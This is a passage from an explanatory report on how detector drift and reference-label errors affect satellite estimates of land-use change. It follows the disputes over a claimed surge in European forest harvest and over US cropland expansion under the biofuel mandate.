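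The JRC team also compared large and small patches of logging. If the program had mainly become better at detecting small disturbances, small patches should have increased more. Instead, patches of at least two hectares increased by 59% between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018, and smaller ones by 50%. This would be good evidence that the increase did not come mainly from better detection if small patches were the only ones that had been hard to detect. But foresters often thin a whole stand at once, removing some trees so that the others can grow. A program that has started detecting thinning will therefore add large patches too.

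### An undocumented change

Palahí and colleagues wrote that the Global Forest Watch website advised against using the map for trends. The JRC team replied that the website had warned only about comparing the years before and after 2011, and that the team had started its comparison in 2011 for that reason. The record supports the JRC team. In its post about the 2016 data, Global Forest Watch described one version of the program for 2001–2010 and another for 2011–2016, and did not mention a change in 2015.

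Other users had missed it too. In *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini list four published studies that don't discuss a fault in the map, though their figures jump between 2015 and 2016. One is a global carbon study co-written by developers of the map, and another is a study of logging in Norway co-written by Breidenbach.

In notes from 2015, the University of Maryland had warned more generally that images from the new Landsat 8 satellite might make the map more sensitive and that nobody had fully validated the results. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues quote these notes in a later answer to the JRC team. The warning concerned a satellite in use since 2013, not the program change in 2015. The producers described the 2015 improvement publicly on 28 April 2021, the day *Nature* published the critics' comments and the JRC reply.

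The missing documentation explains how the mistake happened and makes the JRC team less to blame, but it doesn't make the original trend any more reliable. A reference sample from each period would have exposed the change even if nobody had announced it.

### The JRC team's own sample

The JRC team then drew such a sample in Finland and Sweden, with 1,846 points where the map showed loss and 3,491 where it showed standing forest. Analysts looked at each point on aerial photographs and other very detailed images. They recorded a harvest only if more than half the tree cover in the pixel had gone, which limits the estimate to clear-cuts. They dated each harvest by looking for a sudden drop in a greenness index calculated from Landsat images.

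| Finland and Sweden | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map count, hectares per year | 381,000 | 587,000 | +54% |
| Sample estimate, hectares per year | 387,000 | 523,000 | +35% ± 16% |
| Producer's accuracy | 83.1% | 84.3% | |
| User's accuracy | 84.3% | 75.1% | |
| Counted area ÷ estimated area | 0.99 | 1.12 | |

The 54% in this table is for Finland and Sweden combined. The original article reported 54% for Finland and 36% for Sweden, which cannot average to 54%, so those figures must be relative to a different baseline, probably 2004–2015, which the article used for some of its comparisons.

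The map count was almost exactly right in the first period and 12% too high in the second. That change accounts for about a third of the reported increase, as the JRC team concluded. In this sample, the map hardly improved at finding clear-cuts, but a larger share of what it marked as loss was something else. With the newer program, points where less than half the tree cover had disappeared rose from 16% to 25% of the mapped loss. Many were probably thinnings, which are real logging but not the kind that the JRC team wanted to measure. Thinnings typically remove 20–40% of the wood, according to Breidenbach and colleagues.

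The sample is weak in the large stratum of standing forest, where the published shares imply that the analysts found only about 24 missed clear-cuts for the first period and 18 for the second. Each represents about 13,600 hectares, and no buffer stratum was used to reduce that weight. The JRC team acknowledged that such small areas of omission are hard to estimate. But the 95% interval for the increase runs from 19% to 51%, so sampling error alone does not explain the gap between this result and the national figure of 10–11%.

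### The test against field plots

Breidenbach and colleagues tested the map against field data from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden. Inventory crews revisit permanent plots every five years, remeasure the trees, note which ones loggers have removed, and record the type and season of the logging. The researchers checked whether the map showed loss at the centre of each plot, using 33,846 observations from 15,565 Finnish plots and 91,304 observations from 28,544 Swedish plots.

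For each year and type of logging, they calculated the map's producer's accuracy by dividing the area the map detected by the total area recorded in the field. Science Norway reports that the map correctly identified about 60–70% of logging up to 2015 and a larger share afterwards. Detection of thinnings also increased. In the map's yearly totals, the area that field crews recorded as final felling (mostly clear-cuts) stayed fairly stable, while the area of detected thinnings grew considerably.

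To remove the drift, the researchers estimated what the map would have shown after 2015 if it had kept its earlier detection rate:

**corrected area = counted area × earlier detection rate ÷ later detection rate**

In the example at the start of this section, this turns the later count of 800 square kilometres into 800 × 60 ÷ 80 = 600, the same as the earlier count. Both figures are still below the true 1,000, but they can be compared with each other.

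The corrected series show no abrupt increase in either country. Breidenbach and colleagues calculate that the original figures of 54% for Finland and 36% for Sweden overstate the rise by 188% and 851%, so the corrected increases are about 19% and 4%. To account for the difference, the detection rate would have risen by roughly 30% in both countries, for example from 65% to 85%.

The corrected series still include thinnings and false positives, and Breidenbach and colleagues state that their method is suited to testing the map, not to measuring the harvested area. But the test shows that the map changed in the years when the surge appeared.

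The two teams disagree on how the map changed. In the JRC sample, the share of clear-cuts that the map found barely changed, from 83.1% to 84.3%. Given sampling error, the true change could be several points, but the rate in the first period could not have been as low as 60–70%. Part of the difference may come from definitions. Final felling in the inventories includes cuts that leave some trees standing to reseed the area, and an older program could easily miss those. The JRC sample counts a pixel in such a cut only if it has lost more than half its tree cover. How each team dated the logging may also have contributed.

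### Was the validation circular?

Validation is circular when the reference labels share the errors of the program they are supposed to test. If clouds hide a clearing from Landsat, both a program that uses Landsat images and a person who labels the same images will miss it. The two will agree, so the program will appear to be right.

Breidenbach and colleagues accused the JRC team of this, arguing that nobody should use Landsat to validate a map made from Landsat. The JRC team replied that its analysts had used aerial photographs to decide whether a harvest took place, and Landsat only to find the year. It added that the program had changed in 2015, whereas the latest satellite had been in service since 2013.

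The reply is convincing on whether a harvest took place. The photographs are an independent and more detailed source, and they showed clear-cuts in the sample that the map had missed. The dates are more open to doubt, and the comparison depends on assigning each clear-cut to the right period. Breidenbach and colleagues say that the JRC team dated the harvests from mosaics, which combine images from several dates, and that cloud cover could shift a harvest to the wrong year.

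The published totals show how large the dating errors would have to be to explain the increase. The sample gives about 3.50 million hectares of clear-cuts over the eight years. At a constant rate, 1.31 million hectares would fall in the last three years, but the JRC team found 1.57 million. The increase would disappear if about one in six of the hectares dated to 2016–2018 had been cut in the earlier period. If one in nine had been, the increase would fall from 35% to 10%.

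One in six seems too many, because a clear-cut causes a sharp drop in greenness that an analyst can see even if the map's program missed it. The better satellite is also an unlikely cause, because it arrived in the middle of the first period. A clear-cut from 2012 that only became visible in 2013 would still count in the right period. Dating errors could plausibly explain some of the increase, but the critics did not measure them. Their blanket rule against Landsat is too strict. Weisse and Potapov themselves recommend checking the map by having people inspect a sample of points on both Landsat time series and high-resolution images.

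### Dates taken from the map

The critics' own test has a similar problem. Field crews often have to estimate when loggers cut a plot, so Breidenbach and colleagues replaced the field date with the map's date wherever both existed. Logging that the map missed kept its field date. The JRC team called this substitution circular as well. It found that the two dates had originally matched on only 35% of the Finnish plots and 20% of the Swedish ones, and the Swedish dates typically differed by about a year.

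Changing the detection program could make harvest appear to rise even if it stayed the same. Suppose loggers make 100 clear-cuts in 2015 and 100 in 2016. The old program finds 60 of the 2015 clear-cuts. The new one finds 80 of the 2016 clear-cuts, plus 15 from 2015 that the old program missed, and it dates all 95 to 2016.

| | Clear-cuts in reality | Really detected on time | Clear-cuts after matching dates | Apparent detection rate |
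|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 60% | 85 | 71% |
| 2016 | 100 | 80% | 115 | 83% |

Matching the dates makes the program's improvement look smaller than it was and creates a false increase in harvest. Both errors favour the JRC team's conclusion. A steady difference of one year could blur the jump in detection, but it could not produce a higher detection rate that lasts for three years. The objection is correct in principle, but it probably does not save the claim of a surge. Breidenbach and colleagues also reply that their method, if anything, makes the map look better than it is.

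### Too few harvested plots

The JRC team objected that few of the more than 120,000 observations concern logging. Only 1–2% of the forest is harvested in a year, and the inventories do not sample areas of mapped loss more heavily, as a stratified design would. Crews had also not yet revisited many of the plots logged since 2016. The team counted about 40% fewer observations per year for 2016–2018 than for 2011–2015.

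The published standard errors support this. For final fellings that the map detected, the errors are 14% to 17% of the yearly area in Finland in 2016–2018, and 10% to 16% in Sweden. A simple random sample would have errors of that size if it contained about 35 to 100 such fellings a year. After averaging over the years in each period, the 95% margin on the change in each country is roughly ±20 percentage points, before allowing for uncertainty in the detection rates.

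That is about as precise as the JRC sample, which has a margin of ±16 points for the two countries together. The field plots are therefore good evidence against an increase of 54%, but they can't rule out one of 20%. Stratification would have made them more efficient, but as Breidenbach and colleagues point out, a valid test doesn't require it.

The JRC team also claimed that the test could not fully assess false positives, which is only partly right. Breidenbach and colleagues estimated the area where the map showed loss but the field crews had recorded none, though they left that area in the corrected series.

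### Storms, insects and the French figures

Salvage logging, the removal of trees killed by storms and bark beetles, was another possible explanation for the surge. Palahí and colleagues showed that some of the supposed harvesting hotspots had known storm or insect damage. The JRC team compared its estimates of salvage logging with reports from 15 countries. Its method had found 6.3 million cubic metres a year in 2011–2015 and 31.7 million in 2016–2018. The countries reported 41.7 million and 66.6 million for the same periods.

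The JRC method therefore missed most of the salvage logging in the first period and more than half in the second, yet it got the increase right, at about 25 million cubic metres in both sources. It missed nearly the same amount in each period, so subtracting one period from the other removed the error. An error that was a constant share of the total would not have cancelled. The agreement supports the trend for the 15 countries together, but it is weak evidence that the attribution is right in any particular place.

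In France, the JRC team had reported a 30% increase in harvested area between 2004–2015 and 2016–2018. Picard, Leban and colleagues (2021), in *Recent increase in European forest harvests as based on area estimates*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical test for the most likely year of change. That year was 2012, and the average harvested area after it was 24% lower than before. Much of the difference between the two results comes from 2010, when foresters were clearing up after the storm Klaus. The JRC team left storm losses out of its 30% figure, but Picard and colleagues included them.

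The JRC team had also written that its French figures matched harvest statistics fairly well. Picard and colleagues found that this match depended on a single year, 2010, and that the mapped area did not correlate significantly with any of three national measures of harvested wood. But those measures also disagreed with each other, and two of them tended to move in opposite directions. Picard and colleagues therefore conclude only that nobody can say whether the harvest rose.

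### How much the harvest really rose

Some of the disagreement arose because critics read the 69% as an increase in all harvested wood, while the map mainly shows clear-cuts. Grassi and colleagues estimate that clear-cuts supply about half of the wood harvested in the EU. They regret that the original abstract did not make the map's limitation clear.

| Estimate for Finland and Sweden | What it measures | Increase |
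|---|---|---|
| JRC map count | All detected logging, area | 54% |
| JRC sample | Clear-cuts, area | 35% ± 16% |
| Breidenbach and colleagues, corrected map | Detected logging, area | about 19% in Finland, 4% in Sweden |
| Wernick and colleagues, national data | All harvest, volume | 10–11% |

The lower figures could be consistent with the JRC sample, because they measure total volume and not just wood from clear-cuts. If clear-cuts supplied half the wood in these two countries and other logging stayed the same, a 10–11% increase in total volume would mean a 20–22% increase from clear-cuts, which is just inside the sample's range. If clear-cuts supplied more than half, the implied increase from clear-cuts would be smaller.

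Official sources differ somewhat. *Harvested forest area in Europe did not increase abruptly*, from NIBIO, the Norwegian institute where Breidenbach works, describes a moderate increase in Finland and no change in Sweden. Per Kristian Rørstad, a forest researcher whom Science Norway asked for an outside view, said the combined harvest of Norway, Sweden and Finland had fluctuated around 150 million cubic metres a year for 15 to 20 years. A much larger harvested area would have produced much more timber, unless loggers had moved to thinner forests.

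The evidence best supports a moderate increase in clear-cutting in Finland and Sweden, perhaps 10–20%. The original count overstated the increase, though there probably was one. The size of the change across the EU is less certain, because both detailed tests covered only those two countries. Grassi and colleagues applied their one-third reduction to the whole EU, but only as a rough adjustment.

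The argument continued when Eduardo Rojas Briales, a forestry lecturer and former deputy director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, criticised a later article on Europe's forest carbon that shares four authors with the 2020 study. He objected to drawing conclusions from such short time series and said the article relied on secondary sources. If it does, it adds no new measurement of the harvest.

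### The map since the dispute

In April 2021, Weisse and Potapov announced that the map's producers were working on a "version 2.0", which would apply the same program to every year from 2001. Global Forest Watch had described a similar plan in its post about the 2016 data. The release covering the years up to 2025 is still numbered 1.13 in Google's Earth Engine catalogue, which suggests that version 2.0 has not appeared.

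The detector has changed again. Global Forest Review's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* lists newly processed Landsat data and locally calibrated models for 2018–2022. For 2023–2024, the producers added data from the alert system DIST-ALERT to catch losses late in the year. In 2021, Weisse and Potapov advised users that the years after 2015 were fairly safe to compare, because the methods had barely changed since then. That advice no longer holds for a series that runs to 2025.

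Finding losses sooner can create a temporary surge in recorded losses even if the program finds no more in total. Suppose the map used to record 10% of each year's losses a year late. In its first year, a faster system would record all of that year's losses plus the leftover 10% from the year before. The count would rise by 10% and then fall back. Some delay remains, and Global Forest Watch (2026) cautions that fire losses in the 2025 data include some fires from late 2024.

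The producers now compare their trends with those of other monitoring systems. Between 2024 and 2025, the map showed a 41% fall in primary forest loss from causes other than fire in the Brazilian Amazon, while Brazil's official system showed a 12% fall in deforestation. The two use different twelve-month periods and definitions of loss. Excluding patches too small for the Brazilian system changed the map's figure only slightly, to 39%. Such comparisons can confirm the direction of a trend, but they do not show which system measures the size of the change correctly.

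Weisse and Potapov also suggest three-year moving averages, which smooth out late detections and years with few images but do not remove the effect of a lasting change in sensitivity. In the example at the start of this section, the false increase from 600 to 800 square kilometres would take three years to appear in full and would look more like a gradual trend.

Reprocessing all the years with one program would remove the drift that the program causes, but the satellites and the number of clear images would still vary. Weisse and Potapov therefore regard a reference sample as the most robust way to measure a trend, but accept that not every project can afford one. The sample has to cover both periods, with equally good reference labels in each. If aerial photographs are sharper or more frequent in the later years, the people checking them will find more of the logging that the map missed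 in those years, and the reference data will drift too.

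## Comparing two maps: the disputed growth of United States cropland

The European harvest dispute concerned a map that records forest loss directly. Analysts also measure change by comparing land cover maps from two different years and counting the pixels whose class differs. This is risky because little land changes use within a few years, while a mistake in either map can be counted as change.

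Suppose that two maps each label 97% of pixels correctly as cropland or other land, and that nothing changed on the ground between them. A pixel appears to change whenever exactly one of the maps is wrong. If the errors in the two maps are independent, the share of such pixels is:

**0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%**

In a million pixels, that makes 58,200 false conversions. If 10,000 pixels really changed, the comparison would show about 9,400 of those changes and 57,600 false ones, so only 14% of the mapped change would be real.

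The assumption that the two maps' errors are independent matters a lot here. If both maps mislabeled exactly the same pixels, their errors would produce no false change. Real maps fall between full independence and complete overlap. A mixed pixel at the edge of a field may get the same wrong label every year, while a cloudy spring causes errors in one year only.

False conversions also affect some totals more than others. Gross conversion, the area that became cropland, includes every false gain. Net growth subtracts the area that stopped being cropland, so false gains and false losses cancel if they are equally common. They stop cancelling when the map's bias changes between the two years, which is another case of detector drift.

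### The Cropland Data Layer

The most detailed record of American farmland is the Cropland Data Layer, an annual map that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) makes from satellite images. It has covered the whole country except Alaska and Hawaii since 2008 and distinguishes more than a hundred crops. Lark, Schelly and Gibbs (2021) explain in *Accuracy, Bias, and Improvements in Mapping Crops and Cropland* that the department's statistics agency trains the crop classes on records of what farmers in government programmes planted in each field, and relies on a second satellite map, the National Land Cover Database, for grassland, forest and other land.

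The map has improved over the years, thanks to more satellite images, a better classification method and more training data. It missed more cropland than it wrongly added, but this undercount shrank from 2.22% in 2008 to 1.29% in 2012. The map therefore showed 97.78% of the true cropland area in 2008 and 98.71% in 2012. Even if the true area hadn't changed, the map would show growth of 0.95% (98.71 ÷ 97.78). On roughly 281 million acres of cropland, that is about 2.7 million acres (an acre is 0.4 hectares).

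The drift can be much larger for a single crop. Lark and colleagues calculate that the map undercounted alfalfa by 12.6% in 2008 and by only 1.6% in 2016, relative to the farm records. Comparing the two pixel counts would therefore show the alfalfa area growing by almost 13% even if it had not changed.

Grassland is harder to map than the main crops. For South Dakota in 2012, the grassland class had a published producer's accuracy of 86% and a user's accuracy of 39%. Their ratio is 2.2, so the map contained more than twice as much grassland as the reference data. An analyst who counted every pixel that changed from "grassland" to "corn" as ploughed prairie would include many fields that had been cropland all along.

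The factor of 2.2 is probably too high for the state as a whole because the reference data are not a probability sample. They come mostly from farms in government programmes, so they contain too much cropland. The national figures that Lark and colleagues derive from the same source show how much this can distort user's accuracy. In 2012, 32% of the reference pixels mapped as grassland or pasture were cropland. Applied to the 384 million acres in that class, this rate would mean 123 million acres of cropland missed by the map. But the same data also indicate that the map found 95% of all cropland, which would leave only about 15 million acres missed, so the two rates cannot both hold for the country.

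### The 2015 estimate

The accuracy of this map became a political question because of the Renewable Fuel Standard, the federal programme that requires fuel suppliers to blend biofuels such as corn ethanol into their fuel. Crops count towards the requirement only if they come from land cleared or cultivated before December 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors this rule with national cropland totals, which can stay flat while farmers plough up grassland in one place and abandon fields in another.

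In *Cropland expansion outpaces agricultural and biofuel policies in the United States*, Lark, Salmon and Gibbs (2015) used the Cropland Data Layer to examine the changes behind those totals. They estimated that farmers converted 7.34 million acres to cropland between 2008 and 2012 and took 4.36 million acres out of production, for a net gain of 2.98 million acres. Of the converted land, 77% had been grassland. Corn was the first crop on 1.94 million acres of it and soybeans on about 1.5 million, and they argued that all of this could be ineligible for the biofuel programme.

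They knew that simply subtracting the 2008 map from the 2012 map would give a poor answer, and they applied several corrections:

- They merged all the map's classes into crop and non-crop, so that confusing corn with soybeans, or pasture with hay, no longer mattered.
- They used all five yearly maps and counted a conversion only if the land switched once and did not switch back. Land that went in and out of cultivation, 9.4 million acres, went into a separate category.
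- They removed patches smaller than 15 acres, since isolated pixels and thin strips are often errors.
- They discarded any new cropland that the National Land Cover Database had already shown as cultivated in 2001 or 2006.

The five-year rule works well against random errors. If each yearly map independently misclassifies about 3% of pixels, unchanged grassland looks like a field ploughed in 2011 only when the 2011 and 2012 maps are both wrong, which happens to fewer than one pixel in a thousand. The rule is weaker at the end of the series, where a single error in 2012 can look like a conversion in that year. This would affect 2.7% of unchanged grassland unless another filter removed the error.

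The rule does not remove false gains that appear because the map gradually improved. A field that the program missed in 2008 and 2009 and recognised from 2010 onwards has the same history in the map as a field that was really converted. The last correction fixes this only if the older database had correctly identified the field as cropland. It also removes only false gains, so false losses remain.

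Lark and colleagues cited a USDA survey, which estimated a net increase of 2.6 million acres over the same years, as evidence that the corrections worked. The survey supports their net figure, but it is much weaker support for the 7.34 million acres, because many pairs of gains and losses give the same net increase.

### Objections from the ethanol industry and others

Much of the criticism was written or commissioned by people with a stake in the outcome. The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents American ethanol producers, commissioned Pritsolas and Pearson's *Critical Review of Supporting Literature on Land Use Change* after the EPA cited the 2015 estimate in a report to Congress. Ethanol producers benefit if regulators believe corn has displaced little grassland. Their interest is a reason to check the review's choices carefully, but most of its arguments rest on public data.

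Its best evidence concerns Iowa, the largest ethanol producer. The review compares the map's pixel counts with USDA's official crop areas in two districts.

| District of Iowa | Crop | Map count as share of official area, 2008 | 2012 | False growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North central | Corn | 94.5% | 94.2% | none |
| North central | Soybeans | 96.1% | 95.3% | −1% |
| South central | Corn | 83.3% | 99.4% | 19% |
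| South central | Soybeans | 81.2% | 99.7% | 23% |

In the north, where corn and soybeans cover most of the land, the map barely changed. In the hillier south, where fields mix with pasture, it went from omitting almost a fifth of both crops to including nearly all of them. Local drift can therefore be twenty times as large as the national drift of 0.95%, and in Iowa it was large in one of the areas where Lark and colleagues had reported substantial conversion.

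The table tests the original map, however, not the version that Lark and colleagues filtered. The filters should have removed some of the false growth, but the review does not measure how much. It does show that a large gap remained, since the filtered data had a net gain of 263,468 acres for Iowa, while the official figures for field crops without hay rose by only 38,000.

The review found that official national cropland fell by 1.1 million acres between 2008 and 2012, which appears to contradict the increase of 2.6 million acres that Lark and colleagues cited from the same agency. A likely reason is that the agency counts hay as a field crop, while Lark and colleagues treated all hay except alfalfa as non-cropland. A farmer who replaces a meadow of non-alfalfa hay with corn therefore adds to cropland under Lark and colleagues' definition but not under the agency's.

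The choice of starting year also matters. Pritsolas and Pearson note that farmers planted 7.5 million fewer acres of corn in 2008 than in 2007, so growth measured from 2008 starts from an unusually low point. This is a fair objection to attributing the whole increase in corn to a policy whose cut-off was December 2007. The low starting point affects total cropland less, because farmers who cut back on corn often plant something else.

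Reitsma, Clay and colleagues (2015) reached similar conclusions about the map in *Does the U.S. Cropland Data Layer Provide an Accurate Benchmark*. They identified the land use at 14,400 points in South Dakota on detailed images from 2006 and 2012. In 2006 the map correctly labeled 89.2% of the cropland in the east-central part of the state but only 42.6% in the northwest, where ranches dominate. For grassland the pattern was reversed, with 95.2% correctly labeled in the northwest and 38.9% in the southeast. The map tended to label land as whatever type was most common nearby, so its errors were worst along the margins of the farming region, where accuracy matters most for a study of new cropland.

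*Measured extent of agricultural expansion depends on analysis technique* (Dunn, Merz and colleagues, 2017) compared several data sets for 20 counties in the Prairie Pothole Region, a grassland area of the northern plains, and concluded that estimates of change there depend on the data set. The Renewable Fuels Association also hosts this paper on its website. Copenhaver, Hamada and colleagues compared the map with other USDA data for 2007 to 2017. For any one year, the cropland areas were closely correlated, with a squared correlation above 0.95, although the absolute areas differed. Such a correlation is weak evidence that the map measures change correctly. A map that missed 20% of the cropland in every county would correlate perfectly with the true areas. If it missed only 10% a few years later, it would correlate just as well but show growth of 12.5%, even if the actual cropland had not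 changed.

### A check against aerial photographs

Pritsolas and Pearson complained that the 2015 study did not assess the accuracy of its conversion map. Wright and colleagues did so in 2017, in a study of cropland expansion around ethanol plants that reused the same data. They compared a stratified random sample of points with aerial photographs. The first two columns below show the accuracies that Pritsolas and Pearson reproduce, and the third shows the ratio between them.

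| Class in the filtered map | Producer's accuracy | User's accuracy | Counted area ÷ estimated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable non-cropland | 99.6% | 98.0% | 1.02 |
| Stable cropland | 88.6% | 98.0% | 0.90 |
| Converted to cropland | 72.7% | 70.4% | 1.03 |
| Taken out of cropland | 97.5% | 43.2% | 2.26 |

The overall accuracy was 97.5%, but the two classes of change were much less accurate than the rest. Pritsolas and Pearson count this against the 2015 estimate. They are right if the goal is to know which fields farmers converted, since three in ten of the mapped conversions were wrong. But the map missed nearly as much converted land as it wrongly included, so the total of 7.34 million acres would be only about 3% too high.

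The serious bias was in abandoned cropland, which the map showed at more than twice its estimated area. Correcting for this bias reduces abandonment from 4.36 million acres to about 1.9 million. Wright and colleagues also removed 12% of the mapped expansion because it lay on land unfit for crops. Net growth is then about 4.5 million acres with that deduction and 5.4 million without it, both well above the original 2.98 million. The industry's reviewers cite this check against the study, but it suggests that the study understated net growth.

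That result is fragile because it depends on the small number of missed changes found in the large stable strata. Pritsolas and Pearson give the sample size as 150. Even if stable cropland alone had 150 points, each would represent about 1.9 million acres. One more missed abandonment there would double the corrected total for abandoned land and lower the two figures for net growth to about 2.6 and 3.5 million acres, one below the original estimate and one above it. Pritsolas and Pearson also object that Wright and colleagues applied one national correction to abandoned land, although the map's errors differ greatly between regions.

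### The replies of 2017 and 2021

Lark and Gibbs answered some of the criticism in a 2017 article written with two members of the USDA agency that makes the map. They accepted that the agency had designed the map to show crops in a single year, not to track change. They described the shrinking undercount of cropland as a bias that users have to correct, and recommended precautions like those used in the 2015 study.

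Lark and colleagues defend the map more firmly in their 2021 reply. They show that most errors confuse one crop with another or one kind of natural vegetation with another, and that these errors no longer matter once the classes are merged. In 2012, for example, 73% of the pixels that the map wrongly labelled as corn were another crop. For cropland as a whole, user's accuracy was at least 97% in every year from 2008 to 2016. They conclude that the map is valid for monitoring shifts in cropland and that many concerns about its accuracy are unfounded.

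Merging the classes helps, but 97% accuracy is still too low to settle the dispute over cropland growth. In 2012 the merged cropland class had a producer's accuracy of 95.0% and a user's accuracy of 97.4%. With 281 million acres mapped as cropland, the map missed about 14 million acres of cropland and wrongly included about 7 million. Each of these single-year errors is larger than the disputed net growth, which was 3 million acres over four years.

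The 97% is probably also too high. Reference data that overrepresent cropland inflate the measured precision of the cropland class, just as a test set that is half positive inflates the measured precision of a detector of rare cases. The check on other land is also partly circular, because the agency uses the National Land Cover Database both to train the map's non-crop classes and to test them. Lark and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses but argue that the farm records are still useful because they are so extensive. That argument is reasonable for the main crops but less so for grassland.

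They also concede that changes in the map's bias could have distorted estimates of how much corn expanded after the biofuel boom. By their figures, the map undercounted corn by 1.7% in 2008 and overcounted it by 0.4% in 2012, which would create false growth equal to about 2% of the total corn area. The 2015 study reported that corn expanded by 8.6 million acres. By this rough calculation, the change in bias would account for nearly 2 million of those acres.

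### Where the dispute stands in 2025 and 2026

The argument has since moved from how much land farmers converted to how much of the conversion biofuel policy caused. A later study by Lark and colleagues, on greenhouse gas emissions from ethanol, drew new objections from scientists at the US Department of Energy and elsewhere. Growth Energy, another association of biofuel producers, presents their case in *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022). The critics said that their own analysis of satellite images showed false land use changes in the study. Lark and colleagues replied that they had taken the amount, type and regional location of converted land from the National Resources Inventory, a USDA survey that follows a statistical sample of places over time, and not from the Cropland Data Layer.

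That change of source removes the main objection to subtracting maps, though Pearson, Pritsolas and colleagues (2020) had already used the inventory and the farm census in *Assessment of the National Resources Inventory (NRI), the Census of Agriculture*. The critics also object to how the change is explained. Under the Conservation Reserve Program, the government pays farmers to keep sensitive land out of production for 10 to 15 years. The critics argue that when these contracts end and the land returns to crops, the change should not be attributed to ethanol.

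The EPA has taken a middle position. Its 2025 report to Congress, *Biofuels and the Environment*, concludes that the Renewable Fuel Standard modestly increased biofuel production and therefore had a modest negative effect on the environment, smaller than that of the biofuel industry as a whole. Tom Vilsack, then agriculture secretary, still objected to "critical omissions" and overreach in a letter to the Speaker of the House, according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025). In November 2025 the Renewable Fuels Association received another commissioned report, Healy, Unnasch and colleagues' *Advances in Estimation of Land Use Change Emissions Associated with Ethanol* (2025).

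EPA's *Biological Evaluation of the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Set 2 Rule* (2026) estimates the effect of the newest biofuel requirements on cropland mainly from statistical studies, not from a comparison of maps. These studies measure how crop acreage in each county responds to nearby ethanol plants or soybean processors, and to crop prices. The evaluation projects that the proposed requirements for 2026 and 2027 could add 3.4 to 3.7 million acres of cropland by 2027, depending on the economic model used to estimate the effect on prices. Soybean fuels account for 2.6 million of those acres and corn ethanol for 0.1 million.

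No map could remove all the uncertainty in these numbers. The EPA says the effect on corn land may be zero, because producers could export any ethanol that Americans did not buy. It also says imports or higher yields could meet the demand for soybean oil. The agency could not say which land farmers would convert. To assess the risk to endangered species, it picked suitable land at random in 500 simulations (fewer for one group of species) and recorded how often each place was picked.

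Cropland probably expanded by a few million acres between 2008 and 2012, since the USDA survey, the filtered maps and the aerial photographs all indicate growth when hay is excluded. The gross area of converted grassland is less certain, and the maps are least reliable in showing where that grassland was. The share that the biofuel programme caused is still disputed.

### How the department makes its official figures

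USDA bases its official crop areas on surveys rather than pixel counts. Every June, interviewers visit a random sample of land segments, typically about a square mile each, and work with the farmers to record what is growing in every field. The department combines their records with questionnaires sent to farmers.

The map supports the survey. Analysts count the pixels of a crop, say corn, in the segments that interviewers visited and compare the count with the acres recorded on the ground to learn how many real acres correspond to each mapped acre. They then use the regression estimator to apply that relationship to the pixel count for the whole state. If the map misses a tenth of the corn in the sampled segments, the calculation corrects for that shortfall across the state. USDA's *2017 Illinois Cropland Data Layer* lists such acreage estimates as the first purpose of the map. The department's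 Agricultural Statistics Board weighs them alongside the survey results and sets the official number.

Comparing the raw counts for 2012 with the official areas shows why the department makes this effort. Lark and colleagues produced the adjusted figures by correcting each count with the accuracies from the farm records.

| Crop, million acres in 2012 | Map count | Adjusted count | Official planted area | Official harvested area |
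|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 94.98 | 94.57 | 96.41 | 88.85 |
| Alfalfa | 16.17 | 17.06 | 19.21 | 18.83 |
| Barley | 2.85 | 3.22 | 3.68 | 3.27 |
| Oats | 1.29 | 1.72 | 2.75 | 1.09 |

The count is within 2% of the planted area for corn, but 22% too low for barley and 53% too low for oats. The adjustment brought the count closer to the average of planted and harvested area for 10 of the 16 crops that Lark and colleagues could compare, a modest success given how many records it used. For corn, it moved the count slightly further from the planted area.

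Part of the shortfall comes from the correction formula, which reduces or increases the count by the percentage bias. The exact correction divides the count by one plus the bias. The difference is tiny for most crops, but oats have a bias of −34%, so the exact formula gives 1.94 million acres instead of 1.72 million. The remaining gaps come from reference data that do not represent all fields and from ambiguity about whether to count planted or harvested acres, since farmers planted two and a half times as many acres of oats as they harvested.

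### World cropland totals

No ground survey can settle how much cropland the whole world has, and published totals differ by hundreds of millions of hectares. The US Geological Survey's GFSAD30 map, made from 30-metre Landsat images, shows 1.87 billion hectares in 2015, a figure obtained by counting pixels. Potapov and colleagues at the University of Maryland, whose laboratory also makes the forest loss map, published cropland maps for 2003 to 2019 and estimated the area from a sample of reference labels. Their total for 2019 is 1.24 billion hectares, a third less than the GFSAD30 figure, even though they found that cropland had been growing.

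Misclassification explains only a small part of the gap. For cropland in GFSAD30, the reported producer's accuracy is 83.4% and the reported user's accuracy is 78.3%. If these figures hold for the whole map, its cropland total is about 6.5% too high, and correcting it gives 1.76 billion hectares. This removes 0.11 billion hectares of the 0.63 billion hectare gap.

Definitions account for more, because GFSAD30 includes orchards, oil palm and other permanent plantations, which the Maryland team leaves out. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, permanent crops cover somewhat less than 0.2 billion hectares. Subtracting them still leaves a gap of more than 0.3 billion hectares, an area about the size of India. Some of it probably consists of fallow fields and land that farmers cultivate only now and then, since GFSAD30 includes more of both. The rest may come from the reference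 labels, if the people who checked the two maps would have labeled the same patch of ground differently.

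## Errors and definitions in the reference labels

Every estimator described so far treats the reference label as the truth. In practice, the label is a second classification that is slower to produce and usually more accurate than the machine's, but it also contains errors.

### How reviewers arrive at a label

Remote sensing specialists call the procedure for labelling a sampled unit the *response design*. Tyukavina and colleagues want it to serve as a manual for labellers, with typical cases and rules for doubtful ones.

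Reviewers need better evidence than the machine used, such as a field visit or a sharper image. If they have only the same satellite images, they should at least interpret them more carefully than a program does. The evidence should be of the same kind for every unit and date from the same time as the map. Reviewers also have to look at the right spot. In a simulation that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, a one-pixel uncertainty in location made a map with an overall accuracy of 93% appear 7.6% less accurate.

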